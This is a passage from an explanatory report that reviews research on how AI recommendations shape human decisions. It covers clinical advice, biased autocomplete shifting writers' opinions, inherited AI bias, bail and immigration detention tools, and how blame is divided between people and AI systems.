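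The AI found 100 similar past patients for each case and ranked treatments by how many of those patients had died. In an earlier check on the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations seemed better overall than the original doctors' choices, but not in some kinds of complex case. Five specialists who had not seen the AI's output rated every treatment in the experiment, and the researchers counted the top-rated ones as optimal.

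Each physician received one of three forms of advice, and had no advice on one randomly chosen case.

| Form of advice | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

A single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than a list of options to avoid, although the researchers had thought less directive advice might do more to protect physicians' own reasoning. None of the three forms of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice.

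Physicians who saw a recommended treatment chose it 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. Others chose an adjacent treatment, which matched the recommendation on either fluids or vasopressors and was one step away on the other. Adjacent choices rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the recommendation was poor, though this rise could have been due to chance, and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. The difference between these two shifts was statistically significant, which suggests that physicians were adapting poor recommendations rather than just moving toward whatever they saw.

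In one case, the share of physicians who planned to start a vasopressor only under certain conditions rose by 24 percentage points. The AI could not recommend conditional plans, so these physicians were not simply copying it.

Across all cases, when physicians chose something other than the recommended treatment, they chose an adjacent one about 36% of the time if they had not seen the recommendation and 45% of the time if they had. An override count would include all of these adjacent choices as rejections. Part of the rise could be a selection effect, if the physicians who accepted the recommendation were mostly those who would otherwise have chosen a treatment far from it.

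Adapting the advice helped because the AI was often nearly right. When its recommendation was poor, treatments adjacent to the recommended one were far more likely to be optimal than distant ones, so a physician who moved most of the way toward the recommendation often reached a good treatment. Moving that far toward a badly wrong recommendation would have done harm, and six cases are too few to show how often that would happen.

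### Narrowing the options

Anchoring moves an answer along a scale, while narrowing keeps some answers from coming to mind. The sepsis experiment provides some indirect evidence of narrowing. When the AI wrongly advised physicians to avoid good treatments, the share who chose one of those treatments fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Even when the AI's list of options to consider was poor, it raised choices of the listed treatments from 1.8% to 17.8%. In both cases, however, the physicians were following the advice, so the figures don't measure its effect on people who reject it.

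AI advice can also bring up options people had overlooked. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), an earlier study of how clinicians use AI in sepsis decisions, found that participants rarely considered several workable treatments. Three physicians in the later experiment said the AI had helped by suggesting alternatives.

The closest evidence on rejected suggestions comes from research on writing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how AI suggestions that appeared while people were forming their ideas influenced which ideas felt natural to pursue next. It compares this to how news coverage affects which issues the public considers important. It also cautions that the study was not strictly causal. A stronger test would show suggestions to randomly chosen writers and count all the ideas they considered, including those they dropped.

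### How much evidence seems enough

A suggestion can also change the kinds of mistakes people make without changing how many. Suppose two forensic analysts each compare 100 pairs of fingerprints, of which 50 match. The first finds 30 of the matches and wrongly reports 10 of the other pairs as matches. The second finds 40 and wrongly reports 20. Both are right 70 times, but the second accepts weaker evidence and implicates twice as many innocent people.

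Signal detection theory separates these two aspects of judgment. If *H* is the share of real matches that someone reports, *F* is the share of non-matches that they wrongly report, and *Z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold = −0.5 × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Both analysts have a sensitivity of about 1.1, so they are equally good at telling matches from non-matches. The first analyst's threshold is about 0.29 and the second's is −0.29.

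In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures in an experiment with 290 people in the UK. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. They did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. Some participants had no AI. Others saw a yes-or-no recommendation that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A final group could explore the evidence with the AI but got no recommendation.

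Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The threshold for saying that a theme was present was 0.19 lower among people who saw a bare recommendation than among people without AI, and 0.34 lower among those who also saw an explanation. It was not significantly lower among people who explored the evidence without a recommendation. More of the mistakes made by people with recommendations were therefore false alarms, and fewer were missed themes. Marcoccia and colleagues found a drop in refusals to answer, which may be a related effect.

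Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, but a lower threshold is not always worse. Participants without AI were cautious, and in work such as cancer screening, a few more false alarms may be acceptable if fewer cases are missed. However, a hospital or police force that checked only accuracy would not notice the shift. The experiment also combined accepted and rejected recommendations, so some of the shift may come from people who agreed when the AI marked a theme as present.

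Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their experts were members of the public who knew more about this kind of task. They were better than novices at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different. This does not show that recommendations shifted both groups equally, and professionals might respond differently in their own field.

### Opinionated autocomplete

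The most direct evidence that a suggestion can affect people who reject it comes from writing tools. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the rest used an autocomplete tool based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side. About a quarter of those with the tool accepted none of its suggestions.

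People whose tool made suggestions in favour of social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone, and suggestions against social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Some people accepted suggestions to save time. The effect on posts was largest among people who wrote quickly, but it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes.

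The tool also seemed to change people's opinions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose tool favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The 45% includes people who accepted suggestions, and the researchers did not ask for opinions before the experiment.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed both problems in a newer study with 2,582 people. In their first experiment, people who saw suggestions in favour of standardised testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Dolan reports that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. The half-point is an average for everyone with the tool, so this group may have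 shifted less.

Selection probably doesn't explain the shift among people who accepted nothing. Jakesch and colleagues found that people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with them. If that was also true here, those who accepted nothing would have started further than average from the AI's position, which would make an effect harder to see.

People who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing changed their views less than people who used autocomplete, so new information is not the whole explanation either. Dolan lists several possible causes, including that people adjust their opinions to match what they have written and that recently seen arguments come to mind more easily. The second could affect even a writer who used none of the suggestions.

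In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance and then had them write about the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms or voting rights for people with felony convictions. The opinions of people who wrote with the AI again moved toward its position, while those of people who wrote alone did not change. Telling people about the AI's bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect. The study measured only short-term changes, so it does not show whether they fade within days or build up with repeated use.

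### Errors that outlast the AI

A suggestion may also affect decisions that people later make alone. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI was right about most samples but always wrong about one type, in which 40% of the cells were one colour and 60% the other. People could classify these correctly by looking carefully.

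In the second experiment, 100 people worked with the AI and 99 without it, and then everyone worked alone.

| Group | Errors on these samples, first phase | Errors on these samples, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |

People who had used the AI also tended to classify new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of its bias. They might have learned a wrong rule from the AI, or needed time to start looking carefully again. The second phase came straight after the first, so this is evidence only that the effect lasts for minutes.

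Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). That may help with essays, but a similar precaution failed in Vicente and Matute's third experiment. People who first did the task alone had an error rate of 7%. Once they had the AI, their error rate rose to 37%, as high as that of people who had used it from the start.

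Noticing the AI's mistakes did not fully protect people. In the third experiment, 81% of participants noticed some. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings can reduce inherited bias. It also cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions, apparently without intending to.

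The averages in these experiments include people who had followed the AI's wrong advice, and those people may account for most of the bias that carried over. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They switched to its answer in only about 33% of disagreements, yet became more biased themselves. People can therefore pick up an AI's bias even if they usually reject its answer when it differs from theirs, though the rejected answers may not be the cause.

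### Whether people notice the influence

People can try to correct for an influence only if they know about it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* that ChatGPT's moral advice swayed people even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and that they underestimated how much it did. The advice was inconsistent, so the people it swayed were not adopting a settled moral view.

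Autocomplete users were similarly unaware. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% of people whose suggestions matched their views noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose suggestions opposed their views. Only about 20% of the second group thought the tool had influenced their argument. Many of them had accepted few or no suggestions and may have taken this as proof that they had ignored the tool.

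People sometimes notice that an AI has influenced them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three similarly attractive stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a preassigned ranking, and ranked them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to a participant's values and circumstances, the share who reconsidered rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. These participants said they felt more influenced but did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy.

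People whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved more toward the AI's ranking, even though they considered the advice less correct. They had more room to move, which may explain much of this. Even so, thinking poorly of a suggestion and knowing that it has an influence may not be enough to cancel its effect.

### A reason to look again

A suggestion can still influence people who reject it, sometimes for the better. A physician who sees an unexpected recommendation might re-examine the patient and keep her original plan. The decision is still hers, and she now has better grounds for it.

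Only seven of the 158 sepsis physicians who left comments wrote that the AI had made them think harder about a case or re-evaluate it, and five of the seven had seen a single recommended treatment. One spent longer on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". But every physician in the study also answered a set question after each case, and those who saw a single recommendation were the most likely to say that it had made them second-guess their plan. A list of options seems to have taken more effort to interpret and left less attention for the patient.

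In Choi and colleagues' pension experiment, some savers wrongly believed that their first portfolio was clearly better than the AI's. They revised it as much as others did, but moved less of their money in the direction the AI had recommended. The advice may have prompted them to reconsider without persuading them that it was right. The researchers asked about these beliefs only after the savers had revised their portfolios, so some savers may have formed the beliefs to justify what they had done.

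People are most likely to reconsider a question when a suggestion conflicts with what they already think. The wrong answers from Shaw and Nave's chatbot would often have matched people's own first guesses, giving them no reason to check.

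## What it costs to refuse a recommendation

A judge may be confident that a defendant is safe to release and still hesitate if the court's software has recommended detention. If she releases him and he commits a robbery, people will ask why she ignored the recommendation. The recommendation makes being wrong riskier for her, even though it hasn't changed her opinion of the defendant.

The fourth premise of the argument that the person still decides is that refusing a suggestion has no drawbacks. Some drawbacks are easy to see, such as having to fill in a form or convince a manager. Others are only anticipated. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a brief by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), notes that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if its recommendation later proves correct.

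### The same risk, a different decision

Suppose the judge must either release a defendant until his trial or detain him, and thinks there is a probability *p* that he would commit a crime or miss his court date if released. Let *C* be the cost to her of a release that goes wrong, and *D* the cost to her of a needless detention. Releasing him has an expected cost of *pC* and detaining him has one of (1 − *p*)*D*, so she releases him if

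*p* < *D* / (*C* + *D*)

If *D* is 1 and *C* is 9, the cut-off is 10%. Now suppose the legislature recommends releasing defendants like this one. If the judge releases him and he commits a crime, she can say she followed the state's advice. This lowers *C* from 9 to 4 and raises the cut-off to 20%.

Without the recommendation, the judge detained a defendant with a 15% risk because the expected loss was 1.35 for release and 0.85 for detention. With the recommendation, the expected loss for release falls to 0.6, so she releases him even though she still thinks his risk is 15%.

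A recommendation to detain can make a release harder to defend if it goes wrong. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) points out that bad releases are also more visible than needless detentions. A judge may therefore treat *C* as very large even if needless detentions do a lot of harm.

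### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Most systems introduce a recommendation and the prediction behind it at the same time, so researchers usually can't separate their effects. In Kentucky, though, judges could already hear whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high before a June 2011 law added a recommendation against money bail for the two lower levels. The law didn't change how court officers calculated the risk.

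Albright reasons that if recommendations only inform judges, this one should have had no effect, because a judge who already knows a defendant's risk level learns nothing more from a recommendation that follows automatically from it. If recommendations also reduce the blame judges face for mistakes, judges should have demanded money less often from low- and moderate-risk defendants and as often as before from high-risk ones.

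The legislature wanted a large change, since about 90% of cases fell into the two lower levels but judges had been releasing defendants without money bail in only 32% of all cases. Albright studied more than 130,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013 and compared them in two ways.

After the law took effect, the rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones. This was an increase of about 50% over the earlier rate of 31%.

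The other comparison is between defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Someone with 13 risk points is barely less risky than someone with 14, but only the person with 13 received a recommendation. Outcomes for the two groups already differed before the law, because judges heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and because people with 14 points were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Albright therefore subtracted the difference before the law from the difference after it.

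| Cut-off | What differs across it after June 2011 | Gap in release without money bail, before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate/high (13 or 14 points) | Risk level and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low/moderate (5 or 6 points) | Risk level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Among people with 14 points, judges released only 16% without money bail, so the 6.2-percentage-point change at the upper cut-off is an increase of about 40%.

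Both estimates have the same problem. Before the law, judges and court officers could discuss the risk level but didn't have to. The law required them to, so some judges may have started hearing the prediction and the recommendation at the same time.

Albright used the lower cut-off to correct for this. People on either side of it received the same recommendation, so the gap there should reflect only the risk level. The gap before the law was 80% of the gap after it (7.9 versus 9.9 points), which suggests that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. Only the other 20% could have distorted the result at the upper cut-off. The change from "high" to "moderate" could have accounted for at most 8.1 points there, so the distortion was at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. This leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, an increase of 30% to 40%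 for cases near the upper cut-off.

That range adjusts for the confounding but does not account for chance variation. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the 2.0-point change used for the correction was too small to distinguish from zero. The correction also assumes that judges used risk levels equally often at both cut-offs.

A simpler check supports the result. Albright looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. Judges had little need for a label to know that these people were low-risk, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

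The recommendation changed many decisions, even though judges could refuse it with a few words on the phone and did so in about half of the low- and moderate-risk cases by requiring money bail.

Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". That fits the results, but nobody measured how much blame judges expected. The cut-off in the bail example depends only on the ratio of *C* to *D*, so raising *D* from 1 to 2.25 also moves it from 10% to 20%. A judge who took the new law to mean that needless detention was worse than she had thought would therefore behave like one who felt safer from criticism. The recommendation also came from a legislature, so a judge could defend a bad release more confidently than if a chatbot had suggested it.

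### A penalty for being wrong against advice

In Albright's model, a recommendation makes it cheaper to be wrong when following it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, instead assume that it makes it more expensive to be wrong when going against it. If *E* is the extra penalty for a bad release that goes against a recommendation to detain, the judge's cut-off becomes

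*D* / (*C* + *D* + *E*)

With *D* at 1, *C* at 9 and *E* at 10, the risk above which she detains a defendant falls from 10% to 5%. Suppose the recommendation and what she learned in court lead her to put a defendant's risk at 8%. Releasing him has an expected cost of 0.72 and detaining him one of 0.92, so she would release him if there were no penalty. The penalty raises her expected cost of release to 1.52, so she detains him. If *C* and *D* are also the costs to the public, detaining him raises the public's expected cost by 0.2.

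When a judge follows a recommendation to avoid the penalty for refusing it, the court loses the judge's knowledge of things the algorithm missed, which is the reason to have a judge decide. In the model, raising the penalty makes people follow recommendations more often but never improves their decisions. If the penalty is large and the algorithm knows much less than the person, people can do worse with recommendations than with none. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which says that extra information doesn't make decisions worse on average, because the theorem only covers information that people can ignore without penalty.

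McLaughlin and Spiess expect penalties for departing from a recommendation where a bad result brings an audit or a lawsuit. A doctor who harms a patient after departing from a recommended procedure will probably face harder questions than one who followed it. The penalty is also likely to be lopsided, since an unnecessary test rarely causes an outcry.

They show that a similar penalty can arise even when no institution imposes it. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and they may measure both from the recommended action. If losses count double, *E* equals *C*, and the judge's cut-off falls to 1/19, or about 5%. Protecting people from criticism may therefore not be enough to make them feel free to refuse.

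A penalty for mistakes has no effect on someone who is certain of being right, but a burden that comes with every refusal, such as paperwork, can. Suppose every release against a recommendation takes the judge an amount *F* of time and trouble, whatever happens next. Her cut-off is (*D* − *F*) / (*C* + *D*), which is 5% if *F* is 0.5. If *F* is greater than 1, the paperwork bothers her more than a needless detention does, and she will detain even a defendant she knows to be harmless.

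Time pressure can have the same result. The EDPS describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which from 2016 to 2019 matched tax and welfare records to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. Employees were meant to check the automated debt notices, but many sent them on without reviewing them properly because managers set targets for the number of notices, not their accuracy.

### When to withhold a recommendation

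If people are too afraid to go against a particular recommendation, McLaughlin and Spiess advise giving it less often. A system that recommends detention above a 10% risk might work better with a higher cut-off, even if 10% would be right for a system that made the decision itself.

They also advise letting the system give no recommendation when it is unsure. In their simplest example, the algorithm's evidence is spread evenly from reassuring to worrying. If judges didn't fear going against the algorithm, it would do best to recommend release for the most reassuring third of cases, detention for the most worrying third, and neither for the rest. If judges fear releasing people against a recommendation to detain, both boundaries should move toward the worrying end, so the system recommends detention less often. With well-chosen boundaries, judge and algorithm together do at least as well as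 either would alone.

When a judge already sees the full risk score, a recommendation adds no information and can only distort her decision, so in this model the designer should leave it out. A score can also act as a recommendation, because many people would read "80% risk" as advice to detain. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest withholding middling scores as well. This gives judges less information, which would be a mistake if they could refuse a recommendation without any downside, but it lets them use what they know where the algorithm helps least.

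All of this is theory, and it assumes that withholding a recommendation has no drawback of its own. But a judge might worry that a missing score means something is wrong with the case. The designer also needs to know roughly how much people fear going against the system, which few organisations have measured.

The advice changes if judges misjudged the harm of each error to begin with. Suppose a bad release does four times as much harm as a needless detention, but judges act as if it did nine times as much because only bad releases make the news. A recommendation that moves their cut-off from 10% to 20% then corrects a mistake, and McLaughlin and Spiess accept that pressure to comply can improve decisions here. Kentucky's legislature evidently thought that judges were demanding money too often. Albright measured judges' decisions but not how released defendants behaved, so the study can't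 show whether the legislature was right.

### Immigration officers and their supervisors

When staff are under pressure to follow recommendations, an organisation can change its policy by changing its software. On 5 June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) altered the tool its officers use to decide whether to detain people in immigration cases. The tool could previously recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor, but after the change it never recommended release.

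*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions made just before and after the change to the tool. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases, but officers overrode these recommendations only slightly more often than before. Releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

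The same update also changed the scores for the risk that someone would flee and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. Hausman can't separate the effect of losing the release recommendation from the effect of the new scores, so this is weaker evidence than Albright's about recommendations on their own.

The officers may also have been following the new government as much as the tool. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), a working paper on the same agency, dates the change in releases to February 2017, soon after Donald Trump became president, when officers began to disagree with the tool's recommendations. If that is right, the June update partly wrote into the software what officers were already doing, though a gradual shift since February wouldn't easily explain a sudden drop in June.

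Before the update, ICE officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release someone, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no court where judges so rarely reject a recommendation to detain, and suggests that officers' lack of independence may explain the difference. Unlike judges, who can disagree with a risk tool without asking anyone, ICE officers answer to a supervisor.

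Later scrutiny has given officers another reason to be careful about releasing people. According to the news site HSToday, an inspector general's report found that in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years ICE released 3% of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining. Inspectors sampled 266 of these releases and judged that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 71% of them. The sample did not include decisions to detain someone as recommended.

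### What a 95% agreement rate shows

ICE's figures imply that officers followed 97% of recommendations to detain. Spanish police followed VioGén's domestic violence scores about as often, 95% of the time. The Spanish figure comes from a 2014 study, though the EDPS credits it to an outside audit that repeated it, Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022). The audit had no access to the system's own data. The figure also predates the current protocol for assessing risk, which the Spanish interior ministry introduced in January 2025 (*Instrucción 1/2025*).

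Officers may be treating the score as more than a recommendation and handing their judgment over to the system, as Eticas concludes from the 95% figure, but the figure doesn't prove it. An officer first goes through a questionnaire with the woman who has reported violence and marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The system adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, so an officer who agrees with the result may be agreeing partly with their own answers.

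The ways officers can disagree with the score matter too. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* says that officers can raise it if they think a woman is in greater danger. If they can't lower it, the 95% includes every case in which an officer thought the score was too high. Raising it also makes more work for the police, since a higher level commits them to more protection, which can mean guarding the woman's house. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the system less as their workload grows.

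As with the MIT Solve evaluators, the sign of a recommendation's influence is how much more often people agree with it once they see it. The two police forces in this table are invented, and the Kentucky figures are for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

| | Decisions matching the recommendation, without seeing it | With it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police force A | 94% | 95% | 1 point |
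| Police force B | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| Kentucky judges | 31% | About 46% | About 15 points |

Both police forces have the same agreement rate, but the system hardly influences force A and influences the other a great deal. Kentucky's judges have a much lower agreement rate than either force, yet the recommendation changed far more of their decisions than it did in force A. A low agreement rate therefore doesn't prove that people are free of a system's influence.

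A high acceptance rate limits how many mistakes people can correct. If officers change 5% of scores and the system is wrong in 15% of cases, at least 10% of all cases end with a wrong score, even if every change is an improvement. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, the same officers could be catching every error. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the Spanish government has not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works, so outsiders can't tell which error rate is closer to the real one.

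An overall rate can also hide differences between recommendations. ICE's officers almost always followed advice to detain and usually rejected advice to release, so an auditor could learn more by counting the two separately. An auditor could learn still more by checking what happens when a system starts giving different recommendations in similar cases. People who judge each case for themselves should then disagree with the system more often, but disagreement among ICE's officers barely rose. Spain's new protocol could allow the same test if it changed the scores of similar cases and the ministry published the records.

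## Who is held responsible for the outcome

A judge who is afraid to overrule a recommendation is guessing how other people would react if the decision went wrong. Blame from others is only one kind of responsibility. Suppose a loan officer follows a program's advice and turns down qualified applicants from one ethnic group. She may feel that the program made the decision, while the applicants blame her and a court makes the bank pay. Felt responsibility is her own sense of what she answers for, attributed responsibility is the applicants' judgment, and legal responsibility is the court's. Each can change without the others. For instance, a new law could make the software company pay instead of the bank without changing how responsible the officer feels or how much the applicants blame her.

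### Sharing blame with a program or a colleague

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of how people assign responsibility, with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a bank team that had made a harmful mistake with loans. The team was an employee and either an AI system or a second employee. An internal investigation found the team responsible, but nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants then divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 (none of it on the employee) to 100 (all of it).

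| Mistake | Who the employee was | Employee's share, paired with an AI | Employee's share, paired with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified financial information (study 2) | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans too big to repay (study 3) | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
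| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

People held the employee about 10 points more responsible when the partner was an AI, even when they had to imagine being that employee. This is surprising, because people usually try to shift blame away from themselves, and an AI seems easy to blame. They did hold themselves less responsible than they held others, by 8 to 10 points in the fourth study, but they did so with either kind of partner. The seriousness of the mistake made no clear difference. The wrong file numbers only forced another team to work overtime.

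Participants still assigned the AI at least a third of the responsibility in every version, and slightly more than half in the first study. No participants judged an employee who had worked alone, but such a person would presumably get nearly all the blame. Working with an AI may therefore reduce someone's share of the blame, but by less than working with a colleague does.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the cause is perceived autonomy, or how freely each partner seems to act. People blame an employee less for carrying out an order than for acting independently. If they see an AI as working within limits set by others, its human partner looks like the one who could have questioned the result. In the second study, participants rated the employee's autonomy relative to the partner's at about 71 out of 100 when the partner was an AI and 53 when it was a person. In the researchers' analysis, this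 difference accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI raised the employee's share.

That evidence is only suggestive, since participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility and may have made their answers consistent. The researchers also hadn't registered their predictions in advance. Two rival explanations had less support, though. Participants thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but this didn't predict how they divided responsibility. The AI also didn't make them feel that their worth was under threat.

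In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. Systems that only advise are at the supervised end of that range, so a person who is officially free to reject the advice should expect more of the blame.

It is debatable whether giving the human a larger share of the responsibility is a mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that an even split would have been right, because nothing in the story suggested that either partner was more responsible. But someone who believes that software can't be morally responsible has good reason to assign all of the responsibility to the human. The slider also didn't let people assign any to the bank that chose the system or the company that built it.

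### Punishment for following bad advice

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) had people judge others' choices by spending points, which ratings don't require. Sixty participants chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or from another person, which urged either the selfish or the generous option. Then 633 Americans evaluated such choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each one, and every point spent took three from the person who made the choice.

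Evaluators punished a selfish choice a little less when advice had encouraged it, and more when the person had ignored advice to be generous. They spent an average of 5.4 points on punishment when there was no advice, 4.3 when the advice had encouraged selfishness, and 6.1 when it had urged generosity.

Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no detectable difference. The researchers had predicted that people who followed selfish human advice would be judged more leniently, but the averages were almost identical (4.35 for human advice and 4.33 for AI advice). With this many evaluators, a true difference of more than about a third of a point is unlikely.

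Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decider and the adviser. When someone had followed selfish advice, they assigned a human adviser 37.8 out of 100 and an AI adviser 35.7. People who followed an AI seemed slightly more responsible for what they did. The lending studies found a difference in the same direction, but this gap is only a fifth as large and comes from an exploratory analysis. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that evaluators knew who had made the selfish choice, while the bank's investigation left that uncertain.

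A 2-point difference in perceived responsibility may be too small to change how much people will pay to punish. The questions also differed, because the slider made evaluators think about both parties, but they could punish only the decider. In a follow-up survey, about a third of those who correctly guessed the punishment results said punishment should focus on the person who made the choice.

The experiment also provides some evidence that people are punished for refusing advice. Evaluators punished even generous deciders slightly more if they had ignored selfish advice than if they had received none (2.2 points against 1.9). The evaluators can hardly have thought that those who ignored the advice had behaved worse, so some seem to have punished them simply for ignoring advice.

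### Drivers with an AI assistant

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) also centres on comparing advice with no advice. In the main study, 746 people read about a driver whose AI assistant could give spoken instructions or make the steering wheel vibrate. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated the driver's and the assistant's responsibility on separate scales from −100 to 100, so blaming one more did not automatically mean blaming the other less.

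Participants rated the driver in a crash 28 points less responsible, and the assistant 47 points more responsible, if the assistant had been active. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the active assistant. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, and participants described it as a tool in every version.

The assistant received much more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones. Its rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash, while the driver's rating was about the same either way. If this holds outside the laboratory, companies that sell advisory systems benefit, because their products get a full share of the credit for successes while users take most of the blame for failures.

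A follow-up with 194 people used the same crash story but removed the AI label from the device. This time, participants did not hold the device more responsible when it was active. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with an AI but not with an ordinary tool. The contrast is clear for the device but less so for the driver, whose rating fell by 17 points with the ordinary tool, compared with 28 points in the main study. In the researchers' model, the 17-point fall could be due to chance, but its margin of error overlaps with that of the 28-point fall, so any warning device may take a little blame off the driver.

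### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that buckles in a collision to protect the people inside. Here the person protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators received much of the blame. An indicator on their control panel had led them to believe that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the order to close it.

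In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the opposite problem, a "responsibility gap" in which a system is so opaque that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does. The lending studies suggest that the public will usually blame someone, often the employee.

Someone is a moral crumple zone only if the blame they receive exceeds the control they had. *Owning Decisions* (2024), a philosophical paper on AI decision support, notes that accountability usually requires both knowledge and control. A loan officer who had the time, information and authority to reject the program's advice meets both conditions and may deserve most of the blame. A loan officer whose managers discouraged overrides, as some managers did in Poland's employment service, had much less control than her job description implies.

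Nyilasy and colleagues didn't vary how much control the employee had. Their results show whom people blame when they aren't told about this, and people seem to assume that the human was in charge. If the employee is officially free to refuse, that assumption is easy to make, so calling a tool "advisory" may protect its supplier from blame even if users are in no position to refuse. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the officer had two minutes for each application. If those participants blamed her as much as the others did, this would be good evidence of a moral crumple zone.

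In Longin and colleagues' study, participants shifted some blame from the driver to the machine, which counts against the strongest version of the idea, that the human takes all the blame. But a machine can't pay damages or lose its job, so the blame people assign to it may have no consequences for anyone.

### What deciders feel they answer for

In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), physicians disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed AI recommendation. One thought that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault".

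Feeling responsible matters partly because people who expect to defend a decision tend to think about it more carefully, so an AI that makes them feel less responsible could make them check less. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for this effect in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). In their experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, both before and after seeing an AI's answer. About half of them also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers manipulated the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and participants never learned how they had done.

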